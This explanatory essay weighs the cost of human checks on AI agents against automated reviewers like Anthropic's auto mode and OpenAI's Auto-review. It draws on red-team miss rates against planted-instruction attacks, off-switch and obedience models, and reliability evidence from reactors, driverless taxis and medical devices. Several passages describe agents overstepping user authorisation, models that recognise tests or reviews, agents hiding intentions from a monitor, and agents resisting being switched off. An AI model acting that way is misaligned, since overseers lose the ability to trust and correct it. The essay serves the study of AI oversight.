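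Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It represents about nine actions, so the true rate for such actions could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample is also an odd one for comparing the model with people, because it includes actions that an employee had already caught.

The reviewing model decides whether the user authorised an action, and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer also scored better on overeager actions without this material. But it then knows less about the situation, and Anthropic has since given it some facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved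 work.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

OpenAI's Auto-review instead checks only requests to act outside a sandbox, a restricted area where the company's coding agent, Codex, can read files, edit the project and run commands freely. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer sees the conversation, the agent's visible updates and the results of its tools, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does.

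Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The agents took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. After four of the seven rejections, the agent found a safer way. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

The two companies' results come from different tests, so they cannot show which reviewer is better.

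| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode | 10,000 ordinary actions | 0.4% blocked |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% missed |
| Auto-review | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Artificial attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% missed |
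| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | 0.9% rejected |

The 0.7% covers only the main kinds of attack. When the researchers included others, such as destructive deletions, the reviewer missed 9.8%, although they say it allowed most of those because they were not serious enough to block.

Outside organisations have also tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of several agents with planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models running with auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result. This supports the argument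 that better models need less checking, at least for this kind of attack.

The reviewer made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Trajectory Labs tested the version of Auto-review available in July, and OpenAI has since released a newer one.

Neither company claims that its reviewer makes human checks unnecessary. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems, and said in March that auto mode might be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers had found ways to mislead it. They add that it does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because it judges only requests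 to leave the sandbox, and that model's request might look harmless. These cautions have not slowed adoption much. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps.

### Do models miss each other's mistakes?

A second model is a poor check if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and there is some evidence that models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from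 different companies.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. As models improved, their mistakes became more alike, and models used as judges tended to favour models similar to themselves.

This could partly explain why auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions but only 5.7% of the artificial data leaks. A Claude model had judged the real actions reasonable when it proposed them, and a Claude model also reviewed them. But the real actions may have been subtler, and with only 52 of them, the difference could be partly due to chance.

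Answering exam questions also differs from reviewing an action. The agent is trying to finish a task, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead, so it might reject an action that the same model would have taken as the agent. OpenAI also found that more powerful reviewers are better at recognising risk and working out what the user intended. Greater capability can therefore reduce the need for human checks by improving the reviewer as well as the agent. But if the best models also make the most similar errors, that will limit how much a better reviewer helps a better agent.

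In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The agent had presumably made the same mistake when it proposed the action. A reviewer model from another company might make it too, because the conversation doesn't show whether the user agreed, but the user could clarify this in a few seconds.

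An automated reviewer can make it much easier for people to supply that kind of answer, because errors are more common among the actions it blocks. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a reviewer has the error rates Anthropic measured in March. It would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 of the harmless ones. A person who checked only those 48 would find that one in six was dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, and research on visual search suggests that people are much better at finding things that are this common. But they would never see the other two dangerous actions, because the reviewer would have allowed them.

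## When is a human check worth its cost?

One can decide whether a person should check a particular kind of action by comparing the average loss a check prevents with the check's average cost.

If p is the failure rate, d the reviewer's catch rate and S the average loss from a wrong action, a check prevents an average loss of p × d × S. The review itself costs c every time. The reviewer will also block a share f of the good actions by mistake, and each mistaken block costs B in lost or delayed work, which adds an average of (1 − p) × f × B. A check therefore pays when

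p × d × S > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Dividing both sides by p × d gives the severity above which it pays:

S > (c + (1 − p) × f × B) / (p × d)

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies similar reasoning to whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Its criterion combines each one's miss and false-alarm rates with the probability of a failure, the costs of wrong decisions, and the benefits of right ones.

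Suppose a review costs $2, or two minutes of somebody's time at $60 an hour, and the reviewer never blocks a good action.

| Failure rate (p) | Catch rate (d) | Severity above which a check pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | $400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $40,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.136 | About $147,000 |

The last row uses the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Even with a reviewer that poor and an agent that good, checking an action that could lose $1 million costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $13.60.

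False alarms raise these thresholds. If the reviewer in the second row wrongly blocks 1% of good actions, and each wrong block costs $50, the threshold rises from $40,000 to $50,000. A reviewer who blocks good and bad actions at the same rate isn't worth paying, however severe the harm. The inequality can still hold for such a reviewer, but only when the action does more harm than good on average, and then the user should forbid the action instead of paying for review.

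A review also costs more than the reviewer's wages. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost as review time multiplied by an hourly rate. For an agent, the cost would also include the delay to work that waits for the answer. Each extra prompt may also make the reviewer less attentive, which lowers d for the other checks.

### What a better model changes

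If a new model cuts p, the probability of an error, tenfold, the loss above which a check is worth its cost rises tenfold, so fewer actions are worth checking. Whether any are still worth checking depends on the largest loss one action can cause. If an agent can issue refunds of at most $100, a $2 check that catches half the errors is no longer worth its cost once p falls below 1 in 25. If the agent can lose $10,000, that point is 1 in 2,500. If there is no limit on the loss, some actions will always be worth checking, however small p is.

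Real-world losses are finite, so the practical question is whether the worst loss an agent can cause is below the threshold. A better model may not help meet that condition. If p falls tenfold and the company responds by giving the agent work with ten times as much at stake, the check is worth the same as before.

A limit on each action can also be misleading when mistakes repeat. If a change in an invoice format makes an agent issue 5,000 wrong refunds of $100 in a day, a person who checks the first one may prevent all of them, so S for that check is closer to $500,000 than to $100.

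Fewer actions are also worth checking when the reviewer gets worse, although this makes nobody safer. The same is true when a person is added to a good automated reviewer, because the person may catch little of what it missed. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode had missed. At that rate, with a p of 1 in 10,000, adding a person is worthwhile only if the potential loss exceeds about $3.5 million. Checking the million-dollar action would prevent an average loss of 57 cents, which is less than the $2 cost of the check. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a human check if the person will rarely catch anything, though a user looking for scope errors in their own project could do much better than the testers did.

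### When averages mislead

The rule treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to losing $100 for certain. That might be true for a large bank, but the loss would bankrupt a company with only $1 million, so that company could sensibly pay more for a check than the check saves on average. People buy fire insurance for the same reason.

Repetition increases the risk. If the company's agent takes 20 such actions every working day, it will take 10,000 in about two years, with a 63% chance of at least one bankrupting mistake. A reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces that chance to 39%, and one who catches 13.6% reduces it only to 58%. Both checks pass the test, but neither makes the arrangement acceptable. The company would do better to make sure that no single action can bankrupt it.

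The rule compares acting unchecked with acting after a two-minute review, so it also leaves out the value of being able to decide later, which matters when a loss is irreversible. Once an agent has deleted a set of old records, nobody can reverse that decision. If the records' owner is back on Monday, waiting until then may do little harm and reveal whether anybody needs them.

Often nobody knows p, the agent's failure rate. Someone might be 90% sure that an agent fails once in 100,000 actions, but think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000. The expected failure rate is then about 1 in 9,200, and the unlikely bad case accounts for over 90% of it. At that rate, a $2 review that catches half the errors is worth its cost if a failure would lose more than about $37,000. If the person were certain of the lower failure rate, the threshold would be $400,000. Being fairly confident that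 an agent is very reliable therefore justifies giving it much less freedom than being certain would.

The rule also leaves out the information that checks provide about p. A company that never reviews its agent's ordinary work won't notice if the agent starts making mistakes, so it may be worth reviewing a random sample of actions that aren't worth checking individually.

### Choosing which actions to check

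So far, we have assumed that every action of a given kind has the same chance p of being wrong. If an agent could estimate this chance for each action, its user could check only the doubtful ones.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should leave a case to someone else. For example, a machine that reads handwritten digits estimates the probability of each digit and normally picks the most likely one. Under Chow's rule, it rejects the image if even the most likely digit has a probability below 1 − t, where t is a number the designer chooses. No other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections, provided that the probabilities are correct. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the version with costs, in which the system should abstain when its expected loss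 from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same idea to language models. An agent should pass a decision to a person when

estimated chance of being right < 1 − (cost of the person's time / cost of an error)

If the person's time costs $2, an error costs $8, and the reviewer is perfect (d = 1 and f = 0), the review rule says the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the agent should ask only when it is less than 50% sure.

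DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, then asked it to act on its prediction or escalate. From the answers, they estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and two other models usually escalated even when the rule was almost always right. Model size did not predict the threshold, so replacing a model with a larger one may result in an agent that escalates much more or much less often.

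Most models also overestimated their own accuracy, in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one condition and 27 too high in another.

Training fixed part of the problem. After the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work out the expected cost step by step, it made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But the prompt gave the model its chance of being right. When the researchers removed that information, the model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. The experiment shows that a model can learn to apply the rule, but a deployed agent also has the harder task of estimating when it is likely to be wrong.

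This is why discrimination, the ability to give failures lower confidence than successes, matters more here than calibration. Suppose an agent gets 10 of its 10,000 actions wrong, and its user has time to check 100. If the 100 actions with the lowest confidence include five of the errors, 1 in 20 of them is wrong, and a $2 review that catches half the errors is worth paying for if an error would cost more than $80. About 1 in 2,000 of the other 9,900 actions is wrong, so the threshold for them is nearly $8,000. Without the confidence ratings, the threshold would be $4,000 for every action. If the ratings are no better than chance, the 100 lowest-rated actions will contain an average of 0.1 errors, the same as a random sample.

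It also matters what the reviewer does after the agent asks. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior one. At the last step, the junior should do so if its estimated chance of being right is below

q − γ / L

where q is the senior's chance of getting it right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the loss from an error. If q is 95%, a junior that is 99% sure should never hand over, however large L is, because the senior would be more likely to make the mistake.

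This differs from the million-dollar example, where a high enough severity always justified a check, because the senior takes over the decision, while the reviewer in that example can only block it. A person who would do the whole job worse than the agent may still notice that a command is about to delete the wrong database. As agents become better than people at a task, there is less reason to hand decisions back to a person, but giving that person a veto can still be worthwhile.

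### More work than reviewers can check

The rule assumes that another review can be bought for c whenever it is worth that cost. If a company has a fixed number of reviewers, each check uses time that could have gone to another action. The reviewers should start with the actions where a minute of review prevents the largest expected loss and stop when they run out of time, even though this may leave out many checks that would have been worth their cost.

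He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company as this happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times.

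| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The figures imply that people looked at more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody looked at grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

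This did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One possible explanation is that the company had dropped checks that were no longer worth their cost.

But the evidence for that is thin. He and colleagues note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The number of reversals also doesn't show how severe the failures were, which determines whether the dropped checks would have been worthwhile. Ten thousand harmless changes would look the same in these data as 9,999 harmless ones and a security hole nobody has found yet. The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, and the researchers could not randomise who used AI. They recommend that companies decide in advance which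 changes may go in without human review, and monitor which code people no longer look at.

### When would an agent choose to ask?

An agent that can act without asking partly controls how much supervision it gets. Three formal models describe when an agent trying to benefit a person does better by deferring to them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action but is unsure how much its user would value the result. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the user to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

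Suppose a robot thinks there is a 90% chance that an action is worth 10 to the user and a 10% chance that it does 50 of harm. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly rational user would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting for the user's decision is worth 9 (0.9 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a user is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if the robot is very confident.

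The robot gains 5 by waiting, which is p × S, the value of a perfect and free check. With a less perfect user, the other terms of the review rule come back. If the user blocks 20% of good actions and only half of the bad ones, waiting is worth 4.7, still slightly more than acting. But if a better robot puts the chance of harm at 1%, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting about 7.7, so it should go ahead without asking. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the general result is

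incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how much more likely the user is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the user overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the user's decision when it is uncertain, and less when the user is prone to mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not be able to switch off the car.

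In this model, greater capability can weaken an agent's reason to accept supervision if it makes the agent more certain of what people want. An overconfident agent is worse, because it will be hard to correct when it is wrong. The model assumes that the agent's only aim is to benefit the user, that waiting has no downside, and that the user is the only source of information about what the user wants. With another source, the agent might disable the off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error, and calls the original model's assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

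*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot can obey each order, or use all the orders so far to infer what the person cares about and act on that. An ideal robot that acts on its inferences does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational. The worse the person's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by departing from them.

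This result assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person might care about. When Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models lacked some of the relevant features, the robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did well. For example, if the branch-cleaning agent considers how old a branch is but not who else uses it, more data about the user's past choices will make it more confident without revealing the omission.

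Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot should stay obedient. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, and for each one checks whether it could have made sense of the order on its own. If it often could not, its model is probably missing something, and it should stay obedient. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

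*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act ("play") or defer ("ask"), and at the same time the person chooses whether to let it continue ("trust") or pay attention ("oversee"). The person can change or stop the action only if the agent chose to ask and the person chose to oversee.

Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that if the agent benefits from switching from "ask" to "play" at some step, the switch cannot make the person worse off. The theorem requires two conditions. First, the game must have a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as either player's payoff when that player changes strategy. Second, the person must get no separate benefit from being asked more often. A designer can satisfy both by giving the agent and the person identical rewards, with penalties for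 unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The theorem is then true almost by definition, since whatever benefits one benefits the other. If the agent's and the person's payoffs can differ by up to δ, Overman and Bayati can guarantee a benefit to the person only when the agent gains more than 2δ.

The researchers also tested the idea on simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions don't make clear who the guests are. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. It told the two apart very well, but the researchers had decided which steps were risky and built the penalties around them. A language model also played the human overseer, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people would oversee at the right moments.

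In this game, nobody can overrule an agent that does not ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily. They also cite a 2025 extension of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues, in which private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist being switched off. Such cases may become more common as agents improve, because a more capable agent will more often know things that its supervisor does not.

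## What evidence has let machines act alone in other fields?

Regulators were deciding whether machines could act without a person's approval long before AI agents existed. A long record without failures, the most obvious evidence to ask for, proves less than people tend to expect.

Suppose an agent takes n actions, and somebody checks them all and finds no mistakes. If actions fail independently with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest failure rate they can't rule out is therefore given by

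(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean actions, the agent might still fail once in 100. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean actions, and a single mistake along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000. (The true rate could be far below the bound.)

At 200 actions a day, 30,000 actions take 150 days. Somebody also has to judge whether each one was right, which takes 250 hours at thirty seconds each. If the checker catches only a fraction d of mistakes, n actions with no noticed mistakes give a weaker upper bound on the mistake rate, about 3 / (n × d). Getting the same bound as from 30,000 fully checked actions then takes 60,000 actions if the checker catches half the mistakes, and about 220,000 if the checker is as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught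 13.6%.

The bound also assumes that cases are independent, so 30,000 invoices in the usual format provide almost no evidence about whether an agent will fail on an unusual one.

### How low a rate can testing show?

Some systems need failure rates so low that nobody could test for long enough to demonstrate them. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A critical system that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

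They calculated what someone with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing:

chance of running for another t hours without failing = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

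Fixing software faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults first, and each rare one takes longer to find and improves reliability less when fixed. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

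NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

These results don't rule out useful testing of AI agents. A company can accept a failure rate far above one in a billion when an agent issues small refunds, and a developer can run thousands of simulated refund requests at once. Butler and Finelli found that even very strict testing becomes practical for a system that acts rarely and is quick to test. If such a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take 16 days.

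Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that other writers credit them with a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They also accept that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts then are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. Both are serious for agents, because a simulated customer may never make the ambiguous request that leads to a scope error, and a marking program can detect only the errors it was designed to detect.

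*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n bound, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have a good chance of showing that they were safer at all.

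Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars injured people no more often than human drivers did. Rarer failures take more evidence to measure, so an agent that fails one-tenth as often needs ten times as many actions without a failure to demonstrate its new failure rate.

### Why a good record goes out of date

All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to an engineers' mailing list, quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini makes this point about the driverless car figures. For AI agents, the assumption rarely holds for long. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 about two months after Mythos Preview, but a company whose agent takes 200 actions a day needs five months to collect 30,000 results.

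New tools or a new environment can affect reliability as much as a new model. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability can differ greatly between users, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. For example, OpenAI's model was far less prone to break into infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A clean record under one set of instructions may therefore be very weak evidence of how the same model will behave under another.

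Old evidence still has some value. If a developer's last n products all met some standard, and one knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will meet it at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After five good models, the probability that the sixth is also good is 6/7, or 86%. The sixth is therefore likely to be good, but a 14% chance that it isn't is too high to stop checking million-dollar actions. This estimate also assumes that the sixth model resembles the other five, and no one has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Even a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see only one way to become confident in a repair, which is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

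Unlike aircraft software, language models can sometimes tell that they are in a test, as Mythos Preview apparently did. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, 30,000 tests without a failure show only that it rarely fails in tests. Records from ordinary use are better evidence if somebody checked the results, but a model that can recognise a test might also learn to recognise when people are reviewing its work.

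Regulators and companies have let machines act alone on much weaker evidence than statistical proof of a very low failure rate. They have also relied on other things, which differ by field.

### Reactors that shut themselves down

In nuclear power stations, an automatic protection system shuts down the reactor without waiting for operators to approve it if instruments show that the reactor has gone outside set limits, for example on power or pressure. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Cutting the current drops the rods, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. Loss of electrical power has the same effect, so many equipment faults also lead to a shutdown.

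People are too slow for this job, since some accidents develop in seconds. British designers have traditionally planned for operators to do nothing in the first 30 minutes.

Nobody has shown by operating reactors that their protection systems are as reliable as they need to be. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, had to fail no more than once in every 10 million times it was needed. The requirement for a later British design, the UK EPR, was one in a billion. By the 3/n bound, showing that the systems met these requirements would take 30 million and 3 billion trials without a failure, and real emergencies are far too rare to provide that many.

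Designers rely partly on having more than one system. The Sizewell B nuclear power station has a computer-based protection system and a simpler one that uses no software. If one system failed once in 1,000 demands and the other once in 10,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10 million demands. But experiments with programs written by separate teams found that the programs failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because an input that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Using two different technologies should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

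Regulators can tolerate some uncertainty here because the system can only shut the reactor down, not restart it or raise its power, and a shutdown is nearly always safe. An unnecessary shutdown mainly costs the owner some electricity sales, so designers can set the limits that trigger one cautiously. If the system fails to shut the reactor down, operators can still do it themselves.

A shut-down reactor is still not completely safe, because its fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their cores melted after the tsunami disabled the cooling.

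Some fighter jets have a similar system. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with software that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, perhaps because the pilot has passed out. The software rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who are flying low on purpose.

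### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi must make many more decisions than a reactor's protection system. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Its cars had driven about 6 million miles there since the start of 2019, nearly all with a trained operator in the car. These were far too few miles to estimate a death rate, so most of the statistical evidence came after the cars had begun carrying passengers.

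Waymo's latest figures, published in September 2026, cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. The company reports 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

The total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this means little because that figure applies only to a record with no deaths and comes from a national death rate that includes motorways and country roads. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's data up to March imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 50 for human drivers. A gap this large is very unlikely to be luck. Kalra and Paddock needed billions of miles because they were looking for a 20% reduction in deaths, which are much rarer.

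The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. Waymo assumes that 32% of human crashes with injuries go unreported and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, this gives a human rate of 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, three times the rate in Los Angeles. If the true rate in San Francisco were as low as in Los Angeles, Waymo's reduction there would be 71% instead of 90%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but with either change, Waymo's cars would still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

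Independent researchers found a smaller but still large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the IIHS estimate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, counting crashes that a person would normally report to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

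Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old or have a distracted driver, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This would matter more to someone choosing between a Waymo and a new car with an attentive driver than to a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because they would replace ordinary drivers.

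Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says that overall safety figures can work as publicity and make unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents seem less important. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Stopping is a safe response when one car can't handle a situation, but it is less safe when many cars do it at once.

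An average over 270 million miles can hide a rare situation that all the cars handle badly, though Koopman's complaint does not show that the injury figures are wrong. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says the current system for collecting data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because the company chooses to publish its driverless mileage; other companies don't have to publish theirs.

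The record also covers only some driving conditions. The comparisons exclude motorways, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo does not treat its record as proof that the cars will be safe everywhere. When it announced driverless operation in Denver and three other cities in July, it said that only employees would ride at first. It was also testing its system in a new type of car, and for those tests it restored some human supervision by putting a specialist on board.

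### An eye test without a doctor

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

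Abràmoff and colleagues reported the main trial the same year in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse the results of 819. An independent centre used more detailed images to judge who had the disease. The centre's independence mattered because Abràmoff had founded the company that made the device.

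| | Device referred the patient | Device recommended a retest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

The device caught 87% of the patients it should have referred, against a target of 85% set before the trial. It correctly cleared 90% of the others, against a target of 82.5%. Only 198 patients should have been referred, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 91%, and the trial did not firmly establish that it was above 85%.

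The FDA let a machine act alone even though it had missed one in eight of the patients it was looking for. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a reactor's protection system, but there were good reasons to accept it here. The alternative was often no test at all, since about half of people with diabetes were not seeing an eye doctor every year. A patient the device wrongly clears should be tested again a year later, when the disease will often still be treatable, and a patient it wrongly refers loses only the time and money spent on a visit to a specialist. Littlewood and Strigini had made a similar point about robotic surgery in 1993, that even a moderately dependable machine can reduce the risk of a task at which people often fail.

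The permission was also narrow, covering only one camera model and adults not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. The FDA said doctors should not use the device on patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or blurred vision. It also excluded pregnant women, because the disease can progress quickly during pregnancy and a retest in 12 months might come too late. These exclusions remove many of the patients for whom a wrong answer would do the most harm.

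### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock-trading programs send orders much faster than a person could approve them, so losses can grow quickly when nobody limits a program's mistakes. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, one of the largest American stockbrokers, lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

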